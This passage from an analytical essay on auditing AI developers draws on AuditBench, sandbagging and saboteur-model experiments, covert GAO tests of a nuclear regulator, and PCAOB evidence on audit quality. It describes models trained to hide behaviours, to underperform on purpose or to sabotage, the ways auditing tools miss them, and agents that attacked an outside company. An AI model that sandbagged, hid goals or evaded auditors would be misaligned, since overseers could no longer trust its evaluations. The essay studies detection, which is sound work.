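Tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings raised the investigator's average success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but made it slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger concealment. One tool, which adjusts the model's internal activity and is meant to make its answers more honest, cut overall success to 22 percent. The adjusted models often produced false confessions, which the investigator pursued instead of the real faults.

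These results complicate an influential argument for giving auditors more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to see inside a model, and to see documents about its development, because nobody can try every possible input. It also argued that an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it.

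The experiments support part of this argument. The British team needed permission to train the models before it could expose the second sandbagger. In the hidden-goal game, Anthropic found that the agents' success depended on tools for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data. *AuditBench*, by contrast, found that improved questioning usually worked better than examining the model's internals. But this questioning may also require special access, since chat products don't normally let customers write the beginning of the model's answer or remove the conversation format. *AuditBench* also didn't test access to company records, which an auditor would need to find many faults in how a developer runs its safeguards.

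An auditor can also misread the right evidence. One model grew increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries describing this behavior but concluded that the model was flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A developer's promise of full access should therefore count for little in judging an audit until someone has shown that the auditor can use that access.

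*AuditBench* has limits as a measure of auditors. The investigator could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right, a more lenient standard than a real auditor would face. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate. Although each set of tools had 896 runs, these covered only 14 behaviours in copies of one model. More runs make the average for those behaviours more precise, but they can't show how well the investigator would detect other behaviours.

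### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A detection rate measured on planted faults applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs may be easier to find. They trained each behaviour into a model deliberately and narrowly, and earlier research suggests that such training leaves a small, readable trace. A fault that emerged over a model's whole training might leave no such trace.

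A model that sandbags for its own purposes could also be easier to catch than one trained to do it. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform never need to reason about it, so an auditor can't catch them by reading their reasoning. A model with its own purposes might reveal them there, but it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which a simple password mechanism can't do.

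The results also vary widely with how the researchers planted the fault. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all tools was 51 percent on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, 9 of 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat. An auditor's detection rate would therefore mean little without a description of the faults used to measure it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make that rate a less reliable guide to ordinary use.

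The auditors in these games also knew what kind of problem they were looking for. The British team knew some of its models might be sandbagging, and the Anthropic researcher knew he was looking for saboteurs. An auditor on a routine job has a long list of things to check and a client who says nothing is wrong. I expect auditors to find less under those conditions, but a game can't measure how much less.

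One partial remedy is to test auditors on faults that arose naturally. An oversight body could give an auditor an older model in which the developer later found a serious problem that never became public, along with the records available when the model was released. Such cases may be scarce, and they include only faults that somebody eventually found.

### Covert tests of a nuclear regulator

Public regulators can also be tested with planted faults, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been tested this way repeatedly without warning. The NRC oversees the licensing of radioactive materials, though some states handle licences themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2003 that weaknesses in the licensing programme could let terrorists obtain such materials. The NRC responded with measures including new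 guidance for the staff who examine applications. Judged on procedure, it had dealt with the problem. A congressional subcommittee wanted to know whether the measures were enough, so it asked GAO to test the programme covertly.

In a later test, published in 2016, the controls stopped GAO in two of three cases. In the third, GAO obtained a licence and got commitments from sellers to supply radioactive material in a quantity it considered attractive for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread such material. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed in a reply on the agency's blog that GAO had succeeded in only one case.

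Three attempts are too few to estimate how often the controls fail, since one failure in three is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 91 percent. The test was still worth doing because Congress needed to know whether a determined buyer could get through, and one success showed that this was possible. The same reasoning applies to some AI safeguards where a single failure could cause a disaster, such as those that protect a dangerous model from theft, but the failure rate matters more for routine faults.

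GAO tested the controls again and bought material. Its *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) concluded that the system for verifying licences did not adequately protect against fraudulent purchases. The NRC replied that the operation had never endangered the public, because GAO had kept control throughout. It also reminded licence holders of the verification rules and said that two changes to its regulations would address the method GAO had used. The test therefore measured the regulator's conduct and also changed it, though only another test could show whether the new rules work.

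GAO had advantages that a private critic of an AI regulator would lack. It answers to Congress rather than to the agency it tests, and it has the authority to run a deception that might otherwise be a crime. A state audit office with similar powers could arrange for a developer to file an incident report with a serious omission and see whether California's Office of Emergency Services noticed. The auditors would need to tell the agency the truth soon afterwards so that it could correct its records.

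### Repeating an audit

Planted faults require cooperation, legal authority, or both. Re-performance, in which another auditor repeats the work with equivalent access, needs less preparation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their proposed "auditor of auditors" use it to inspect audits, partly because they want measures of quality that are hard to game. An auditor can tidy its files before an inspection, as financial auditors sometimes have, but it can't easily control what a competent second auditor will find. Researchers have already used such back-checks on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

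Brundage and colleagues also want independent watchdogs to measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This isolates the skill that Buck calls evidence analysis. Two auditors might read the same file on a developer's safeguards and decide separately whether it supports the developer's claims. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which shows that such judgments are unreliable even if nobody knows who erred. Re-performing the audit from the beginning also tests how well each auditor gathers evidence, but disagreements are then harder to explain because the auditors may have looked in different places.

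The share of cases on which auditors agree can be misleading. Suppose two auditors each examine 100 safeguards and each pass 90 of them. If they made their decisions at random, they would still agree on about 82, because both pass nearly everything (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

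If the auditors agree on 84 safeguards, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. κ is low despite the 84 percent agreement rate because the auditors agree on only two failures, and each fails eight safeguards that the other passes. A developer's result would depend heavily on which auditor it hired.

An AI auditor can reach different results when it audits the same model more than once. In *AuditBench*, one model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI, and the auditor identified this in 8 of 16 runs when using one of the tools for reading the model's internals. At that rate, two audits would have about an even chance of disagreeing on whether the behaviour was present. Such an auditor should run several times before anyone relies on a clean result, and the audit report should give the number of runs.

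Auditors can agree with each other and still be wrong. The odd habits in the British game misled one team, and they might well have misled another using the same methods. Two auditors who trained at the same firm and use the same software could have a kappa near 1 and miss the same faults every time.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce the work. They also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, as scientists often do, so that an auditor can't adjust the standard to fit the results.

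Reports from recent years fell well short of this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven specified what access and resources the evaluators had, such as computing power and time. Three gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison for the model. Four stated whether anyone had reviewed the work for quality before publication. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

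The last omission makes re-performance especially difficult. If a second auditor arrives three months later and finds a fault that isn't in the first report, the first auditor may have missed it or the developer may have introduced it since. Stating the exact model version and the conditions under which the conclusions lapse in the first report would help the second auditor tell which happened.

Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly the reports described the work, not the quality of the work. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, could receive full marks for that item. The scores therefore don't show how much an evaluator found or missed. The reports are old by the standards of the field, and later ones may be better.

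The rules in force at the time did little to encourage fuller reporting. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, eight called for disclosure of matters such as conflicts of interest, and two called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources. They also heard in interviews with ten specialists that people mostly judged evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. Published detection rates or re-performance results would give people a better basis for judging evaluators.

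### Estimating what both auditors missed

The findings of two auditors who work separately can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose auditor A finds 12 faults, auditor B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 faults, which suggests that A's detection rate is about 60 percent. If A's 12 faults are 60 percent of the total, the total is

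12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The auditors found 16 different faults between them (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 that neither found. The calculation doesn't require planting faults or waiting for an accident, and it also gives B a detection rate of 50 percent, since B found 6 of A's 12.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Correcting for the small sample gives a total of about 19 faults, with a 95 percent interval that extends to about 25. The auditors might have missed anywhere from zero to nine faults.

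A more serious problem is that the method assumes A is no more likely to find a fault that B found than one that B missed. This assumption is false when the auditors share a blind spot. Suppose there are 20 more faults in records that the developer shows to neither auditor. The true total is now 40 and A's detection rate is 30 percent, but the two lists are unchanged, so the estimate is still 20.

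This can happen even when each auditor has some chance of finding every fault. If there are 10 obvious faults that each auditor finds 90 percent of the time and 30 subtle ones that each finds 10 percent of the time, each auditor finds 12 faults on average, 9 obvious and 3 subtle. Both auditors find about 8.4 of the same faults, nearly all of them obvious, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, when the true total is 40. The auditors would conclude that together they had missed one or two faults when they had missed about 24.

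AI auditors seem likely to have this problem because they often use similar tools and depend on the developer for access. A second auditor who has read the first one's report will make it worse by looking first for the faults already listed. The opposite error occurs if the auditors divide the work. If one looks mainly at the model and the other mainly at computer security, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of missed faults.

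Choosing auditors with different methods but the same scope would reduce these errors, and planting a few faults could show how large they are. For example, if the overlap gives A a detection rate of 60 percent, an oversight body could plant ten subtle faults of the kind it fears both auditors would miss. The estimate looks reasonable, at least for faults like those, if A finds six of them, but if A finds only one, the real number of missed faults is probably much larger than four.

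## How audits can be better controlled without finding more

Planting faults and repeating audits both take a lot of work, so an audit oversight body often just inspects auditors' files. Inspectors record an inspection deficiency when they think a file holds too little evidence for the auditor's opinion, even though the opinion may be right. An oversight body can sharply reduce deficiencies in several ways while auditors find no more faults than before, or even fewer.

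### Checking the controls instead of the work

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described one of these ways in a pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), and a book, *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to fields such as medicine and education, where an auditor often can't judge the work itself. An accountant who can't tell whether a surgeon operates well can still check whether the hospital has a system for reviewing operations and whether staff use it. So auditors check the system, which Power called the "control of control".

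Organisations then reshape themselves to suit the auditor. Value-for-money audits, for example, were meant to make public bodies attend to the effects of their policies. *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, LSE's summary of Power's research, says that in practice these audits drew attention to measurable outputs and cost savings.

The same substitution can easily happen in audits of AI developers. An auditor will struggle to establish whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but will find it much easier to confirm that a committee met before the release, had the test results and recorded a decision. A developer that expects this audit will make sure it has a committee and good minutes, whatever the quality of the tests.

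Checking controls can still be sensible. If one automated system installs the safety filter on every copy of a model, an auditor who examines that system learns more than one who examines twenty copies by hand. But the check is only as informative as the control is effective, and effectiveness is hard to verify. Power mainly interpreted how auditing spread, and did not measure how many faults auditors missed as a result.

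### Rules that people follow and that don't work

Sociologists usually use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation says and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They argue that the usual meaning hides a more common and more consequential gap between what an organisation does and what it is trying to achieve, which they call means–ends decoupling.

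The missing filter from the earlier example is a policy–practice gap, because the framework promised a filter on every copy and one copy ran without it. Suppose the developer installs the filter everywhere, but anyone can get past it by splitting a dangerous request across several harmless-looking conversations. The developer would have kept its promise, but the public would be hardly any safer. An auditor who only compares the configuration records with the framework would catch the first problem but miss the second.

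Bromley and Powell also say that when organisations try to monitor work whose link to results is unclear, their internal structures become more complicated, they constantly reform themselves, and they often divert resources from their main goals. In an AI company, that could mean safety researchers lose research time to filling in forms.

Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) review the research in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* and find that more monitoring tends to close the gap between policy and practice but expose the gap between means and ends. Organisations under scrutiny seriously try to carry out policies they had once adopted for show, and may still miss the goal. In one of the review's examples, the British police introduced part-time working but ended up with only slightly more part-time posts.

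Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, goes further and argues that closing the first gap can widen the second. He writes about voluntary standards for fair trade and the environment, where outsiders can't easily see what producers do or connect it to results. Designers of such standards need concrete, uniform rules, since vague ones let cheats escape. But uniform rules fit varied circumstances badly. Fairtrade's ban on child labour is clear, yet some small farmers said that enforcing it could lower a family's income and so reduce the children's chances of going to school.

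A rule that a developer must run the same 200 test questions before each release would have the same weakness. An auditor could confirm compliance in an afternoon, even if the questions no longer revealed anything about newer models. A rule that a developer must test each model in whatever way suits that model best would serve the purpose better, but an auditor could rarely show that a developer had broken it.

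Wijen's argument is theoretical. Some of the studies he cites report benefits from sustainability standards, while others report a modest effect, no effect or a negative one.

### A hundred hours

Even an auditor with sensible rules has to divide its time. Suppose it has 100 hours and the developer has one serious fault. The auditor spends t hours on tests and d hours on documenting its work, and the inspector judges only the file:

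chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−t/50)

chance of an inspection deficiency = e^(−d/20)

Both formulas are invented, but they have a realistic shape, since each extra hour achieves less than the one before.

| Hours testing | Hours documenting | Fault found | Inspection deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 37% |
| 60 | 40 | 70% | 14% |
| 80 | 40 | 80% | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 86% | 37% |

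If the auditor moves 20 hours from testing to documenting, it goes from the top row to the second. Over 100 such audits, deficiencies fall from about 37 to 14, while missed faults rise from about 20 to 30. The oversight body can truthfully announce that it has cut deficiencies by more than 60 percent, but it can't report the ten or so extra missed faults because nobody knows about them.

The loss comes from the fixed budget. If the client pays for 20 more hours and the auditor spends them on documents, as in the third row, control improves and detection stays at 80 percent. But spending those 20 hours on testing would have raised detection to 86 percent.

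Which split the auditor chooses depends on what each kind of failure costs it. Let a deficiency cost the auditor 1 unit and a missed fault k units on average. The auditor then minimises

e^(−d/20) + k · e^(−t/50), with t + d = 100

The best split is 80/20 when k is about 4.6 and 60/40 when k is about 1.1. An oversight body that quadruples the penalty for a deficiency, through fines or bad publicity, without changing the penalty for a missed fault would therefore produce the shift in the table. In AI, k may be small to begin with, because a missed fault hurts the auditor only if it comes to light, and many faults never cause an incident.

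This is an example of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Deficiencies can be a good guide to quality until auditors have a reason to reduce them. Suppose a thorough auditor works 100 hours and a less thorough one works 50, and both spend four-fifths of their time on testing. The thorough auditor finds 80 percent of faults and has a 37 percent deficiency rate, while the other finds 55 percent and has a 61 percent rate, so the deficiency rate ranks them correctly.

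Once the oversight body starts to penalise deficiencies, the cheap auditor might switch to 20 hours of testing and 30 of documenting. Its deficiency rate would drop to 22 percent, well below the thorough auditor's if the thorough auditor changes nothing, but its detection rate would fall to 33 percent. A developer or minister who chose between them by deficiency rate would now choose the wrong one.

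### Where inspectors look, and what auditors leave out

Inspectors can't read every file, and auditors learn which ones inspectors read. Wijen lists predictable inspections among the usual flaws in the auditing of standards. Suppose an auditor has 80 hours to divide between testing the model's behaviour and testing the company's computer security. There is one fault, equally likely to be in either area, and an auditor who spends t hours on the area containing it finds it with probability 1 − e^(−t/25). With 40 hours on each area, the auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding the fault wherever it is.

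If inspectors always read the files on model behaviour and never those on security, the auditor may shift its time to 60 hours on model behaviour and 20 on security. Detection then rises to 91 percent for model behaviour and falls to 55 percent for security, for 73 percent overall. Measuring outcomes instead of procedures wouldn't help by itself, because an oversight body that planted faults only in the area it usually inspects would also see an improvement.

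In principle, the oversight body can fix this by waiting until the audit is finished and then drawing lots for which area to inspect. The auditor then gains nothing by favouring one area over the other. Wijen gives a related example from clothing and footwear, where the Fair Labor Association sends outside auditors on unannounced visits to large, high-risk producers. He thinks this makes the association more likely to uncover breaches.

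Auditors can also limit an audit to what they can check. Power complained that risk managers concentrate on risks that are easy to audit and ignore the difficult ones. He also thought they looked at each organisation separately and overlooked the connections between them, and LSE considers the financial crisis to have confirmed this second criticism. AI has such connections too. OpenAI's agents traded messages on an outside wiki, and other agents later attacked an outside company. An auditor hired to check OpenAI's written controls could have finished the job without looking at the wiki or the company.

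Narrowing the scope can make an auditor look more accurate. Suppose a developer has ten faults, and an auditor who looks for all of them finds six. If the contract instead excludes the five hardest to find and the auditor finds all the rest, its detection rate within the agreed scope is 100 percent, but the developer learns of five faults instead of six. The auditor's report may state these limits on its second page, but a customer who reads only the conclusion will be misled.

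### Promises that are easy to keep

Developers can have the same effect on an audit by promising less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) explains that companies choose their own methods and standards and must then stick to them. The original bill also barred developers from deploying in New York any model that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, but this ban was dropped when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's SB 53.

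*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, objects that under SB 53 a company could write that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant. A company that regrets a stronger commitment can drop it by publishing an updated policy.

Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI governance, explains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that the law favours developers whose frameworks commit them to little, because breaking one's own framework is a violation. An auditor could use a single configuration record to show that a developer had broken a promise that "every copy of the model has a filter", but could hardly ever show that it had broken a promise to use "appropriate filters where the company considers them necessary".

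A dispute in California gives company lawyers good reason to make safety frameworks vaguer, whichever side is right. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project claimed that this category required safeguards against the model misbehaving by itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability, but believed from substitute tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company said it had complied with the law.

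Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how a company could make an audit easier to pass. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it, which she considers much less detailed than the company's voluntary policy. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against this framework would probably pass it, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Gallagher relies on tracking by the Midas Project, which campaigns for stronger rules, so this is a critic's reading of the two documents.

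A company with a thin framework may still do a lot of safety work. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied American police agencies and their policies on community policing. Agencies that practised it more were more likely to have a formal policy, but the link was weaker among agencies facing more competing pressures. Desai attributes this to organisations avoiding formal commitments so that they can keep expectations low and stay free to change. A developer might likewise run careful tests that it never promises to run. An audit against its framework would then reveal very little about how safe or unsafe it is.

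Strict promises create a different pressure: when a commitment depends on a test result, the company has a strong interest in that result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it produced "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

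For example, Gallagher reports that xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule didn't cover models made for coding. A later model scored 49 percent. Goodhart's law is a reason to give that score less weight than the same score from before the limit existed, though one score just under the limit doesn't show that xAI tuned the model to pass.

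When a developer's framework makes weak promises, assessors can judge the framework itself. Schwab wants them to do this in addition to checking compliance, repeating the developer's capability tests and attacking its safeguards. She considers judging the framework the most important of these tasks, and the hardest because no authoritative standard exists. LawAI describes a proposed federal law under which private auditors would regularly evaluate whether companies were doing enough to reduce risk.

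Both standards and audits have drawn objections. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opposing voice, argues that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Wijen has a similar worry about uniform rules. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, argues that outside auditors find it as hard as developers do to detect critical harm in advance, so compulsory audits would add cost without a demonstrable gain in safety. This objection has some force against auditors who judge whether a whole framework is adequate, but much less against an auditor looking for a missing filter, who needs only the configuration records.

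### What good records make possible

Documentation is worth an auditor's time because, without it, nobody else can tell whether the auditor tested very well or not at all. If the auditor records the model version, the tests and the results, a reviewer can compare them with the developer's logs. An auditor who wanted to fake 50 tests would then have to invent 50 results that match the logs, which may well be harder than running the tests.

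Records also let someone trace an error to the step where it happened. In Anthropic's experiment with saboteur models, the researcher read the conversations behind the automated agent's summary and found two saboteurs that the agent hadn't flagged. They would have been much harder to find if the agent had kept only the summary.

Repeating an audit also depends on records, because a second auditor needs to know what the first one did. In the earlier example, an auditor moved 20 hours into documentation and the detection rate fell from 80 to 70 percent. If the better records allow a reviewer to find a third of the faults the auditor missed, total detection returns to 80 percent, and if the reviewer finds half of them, it reaches 85 percent. The reviewer's time also costs money, and detection stays at 70 percent if nobody reads the records.

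Documentation may also help auditors find faults directly. The laboratory studies of process accountability found that people who expect to justify their decisions tend to search for information more thoroughly. If an hour of documentation therefore contributed as much to detection as half an hour of testing, moving from 80/20 to 60/40 would cut detection from about 83 to 80 percent, a much smaller loss than before.

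Whether more documentation is worthwhile depends on how much there is already. In the original model, the first 20 hours of documentation reduce the deficiency rate by 63 percentage points and lower detection by about 7 points. Going from 40 hours to 60 reduces deficiencies by only 9 points and lowers detection by 15. AI auditing seems to be nearer the start of this curve. Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined didn't specify the evaluators' access and resources. Published reports contain less than working files, but for now most AI evaluators could probably document more without much loss of detection.

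### Telling the two cases apart

An oversight body would see the deficiency rate fall from 37 to 14 percent whether auditors had become worse at detecting faults, become better or stayed the same. To find out which, it would also have to measure detection, by planting similar faults in places the auditors couldn't predict, before and after it tightened its inspections.

With the same power and significance level as in the earlier calculations, about 50 inspected audits in each period would be enough to establish the fall in deficiencies, but establishing a fall in detection from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290 planted faults in each period. An oversight body could therefore have solid evidence that audit files had improved years before it knew that auditors were finding less.

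Time sheets would give an earlier and cheaper hint. If auditors spend more hours on documents and no fewer on tests, improving the files probably hasn't reduced detection. A drop in testing hours is more worrying, although better tools could explain it. Back-checks in areas that inspectors rarely visit would also help. If auditors find more faults in the areas inspectors visit and fewer elsewhere, they have probably just moved their effort.

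It also matters whether anyone uses the audit files. An oversight body could count how often reviewers overturn an auditor's conclusion or trace a missed fault to a particular mistake. If they never do either, the audits may be excellent, or the reviewers may be checking only that the file is complete. The oversight body could find out which by giving reviewers a few files in which the evidence contradicts the conclusion.

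To catch developers that weaken their promises, the auditor could check a developer's conduct against both the old and new versions of its framework for a year after each revision. If the developer with the missing filter had narrowed its promise to cover only customers' copies, it would pass under the new wording but fail under the old, and readers of both results would know that the filter was still off.

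## Evidence from inspecting financial auditors

Researchers have best tested whether inspecting auditors improves their work in financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors of American listed companies for more than twenty years. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, in part because auditors had grown too close to the clients who hired them. It is an independent non-profit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints its board. In 2025, PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

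### How an inspection works

Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It chooses most of the audits it reviews because they look risky, and some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). In 2025 it chose 64 audits from each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which together audit about 80 percent of the American stock market by value.

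Inspectors review the auditor's work on a few areas of the accounts, most often revenue. They read the auditor's files and interview the audit team, but they don't repeat the audit. Suppose a retailer reports $400 million of inventory, and the auditor took that figure from the retailer's warehouse software. An inspector will ask how the auditor knew that the software counts correctly. If the auditor never tested it, the inspector writes up a deficiency, even though the figure may well be correct.

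Inspectors list a deficiency in Part I.A of a public report if it left the audit firm without enough evidence for its opinion. The report names the firm but not the client. Even these findings rarely show that the opinion was wrong. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) examined findings about audits of companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. In their sample, inspectors never stated that the auditor had failed to report a serious weakness.

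Auditors sometimes complain that they did the work and just didn't document it. The PCAOB responds that its inspectors also look for other persuasive evidence that the work was done, but that an auditor's word alone isn't enough.

Before publication, a firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report, and the PCAOB can change it. The firm then has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version. All of this is confidential. Firm-wide problems, such as a culture that puts profit ahead of careful work, go into Part II of the report. The PCAOB publishes these only if the firm fails to fix them within a year. This gives firms a good reason to fix them, but outsiders see mainly the problems that firms failed to fix.

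The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding, so an audit with one finding counts the same as an audit with ten. Because inspectors are more likely to select risky audits, the rate isn't representative of all of a firm's audits.

### Proxies for audit quality

To find out whether inspections improve audits, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the inspectors. They can't observe how many errors an auditor missed, so they use proxies.

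A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is the closest thing to proof that an auditor missed something, but it happens only if someone discovers the error. Suppose 100 companies prepare seriously wrong accounts and their auditors correct 60 before publication. If people later discover half of the other 40, there will be 20 restatements. If they discover only a quarter, there will be 10, and the auditors will seem twice as good even though they corrected the same 60.

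Restatements and deficiencies also suggest very different levels of audit quality. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes from restatement rates that American audit quality seems to have reached historic highs. Yet inspectors found deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). These findings can both be right if many auditors gather too little evidence about accounts that happen to be correct. Doxey and colleagues also found that the board members who choose auditors care most about accuracy, more than about a firm's inspection record.

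Accruals are the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet shown up as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Managers who want to inflate profits often do it there, so researchers estimate a normal level from things like sales growth and the company's equipment, and treat the rest as suspicious:

abnormal accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) − predicted accruals

If a company reports $10 million of profit and $4 million of cash flow, its accruals are $6 million. If the model predicts accruals of $4 million, the other $2 million is abnormal. The managers may have invented $2 million of sales, or a large customer may have ordered in December and paid in January. The measure mixes manipulation with everything the model leaves out, so fast-growing companies can look dishonest.

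Auditors issue a going-concern opinion when they have substantial doubt that a client will survive the next year. Researchers often treat more frequent warnings as a sign of tougher auditing, and they can compare the warnings with later bankruptcies. But the measure is informative only about clients in trouble, and an auditor can issue more warnings out of caution without getting better at predicting which clients will fail. A warning may also frighten lenders and help cause a bankruptcy, which then makes the warning look accurate.

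An adverse control opinion, which says that a client's internal controls have a serious weakness, has the same problem with caution. But it can be checked unusually well, because a company can't seriously misstate its accounts unless its controls have failed. DeFond and Lennox cite Rice and Weber (2012), who found that only 32 percent of companies that restated their accounts had disclosed a related weakness while the accounts were wrong. That is close to a detection rate for naturally occurring faults, although it covers only the misstatements that someone eventually discovered, and companies share the blame with their auditors for the other 68 percent.

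### Evidence that inspections improve audits

The PCAOB inspects every firm that audits American listed companies, so researchers have no uninspected domestic group and use foreign auditors for comparison instead. Some governments have refused to let American inspectors in, and the PCAOB couldn't inspect China-based firms until 2022. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more control weaknesses, and their clients had lower abnormal accruals.

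Governments decided which auditors could be inspected, so the better auditors didn't simply volunteer. The comparison also captures any deterrent effect of possible inspection. However, countries that keep inspectors out may differ from the others in ways that affect audits, and two of the three improvements are increases in warnings, which could come from greater caution rather than better auditing.

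DeFond and Lennox tackled the caution problem directly. In 2009 the SEC worried that auditors were missing control weaknesses, because adverse opinions had become steadily rarer. The PCAOB then told its inspectors to concentrate on control audits. The researchers used the criticism that followed, in reports covering 2010 to 2013, to estimate roughly this relationship:

chance of an adverse opinion = firm effect + year effect + β × deficiency rate in the firm's control audits

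The firm effect compares each firm with itself, so a firm that is always strict doesn't distort the result. The year effect removes changes that affect every firm at once, such as a recession. The remaining effect, β, shows that firms issued more adverse opinions after harsher criticism. The chance that a client received an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent at a firm criticised less than 90 percent of the others, and 5.2 percent at a firm criticised more than 90 percent of them.

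After critical inspection reports, auditors became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time. If auditors had only become more nervous, the extra adverse opinions should have gone to clients more or less at random. Fees also rose, at least among the firms inspected every year, which suggests that auditors did more work. Firms that issued more adverse opinions didn't get better reports at their next inspection, so they had little to gain from issuing them mechanically. The version published in 2017 reaches the same conclusions.

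This is good evidence that auditors found more of the existing problems. It doesn't establish how many of the 32 extra opinions per thousand clients were correct, since many of those clients never restated anything. The study also covers a period when inspectors had singled out one kind of work, so firms may have taken hours from parts of the audit that the researchers didn't examine.

Investors also seem to have noticed the inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that the regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once oversight began. Investors evidently trusted the reported earnings more, which is valuable if that trust was justified, but share prices would have responded the same way if investors had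 merely overestimated the inspectors.

Results from other countries are weaker. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen et al., 2026) covers two decades in which many countries set up bodies like the PCAOB. The researchers compared changes in audit quality in countries that had adopted one with changes elsewhere over the same years. They found some evidence of improvement, but it depended on the measure of quality and the research design. Countries with strong institutions and heavy media coverage of auditing adopted oversight sooner, and their audits might have improved anyway.

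Amsterdam Business School, where one of the paper's authors works, advises readers to interpret the positive effects with care. Elsewhere on its website, the school says that the oversight boards "enhanced audit quality", which is a firmer claim than the paper's abstract makes. Policymakers who rely on summaries could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence.

### Evidence of side effects

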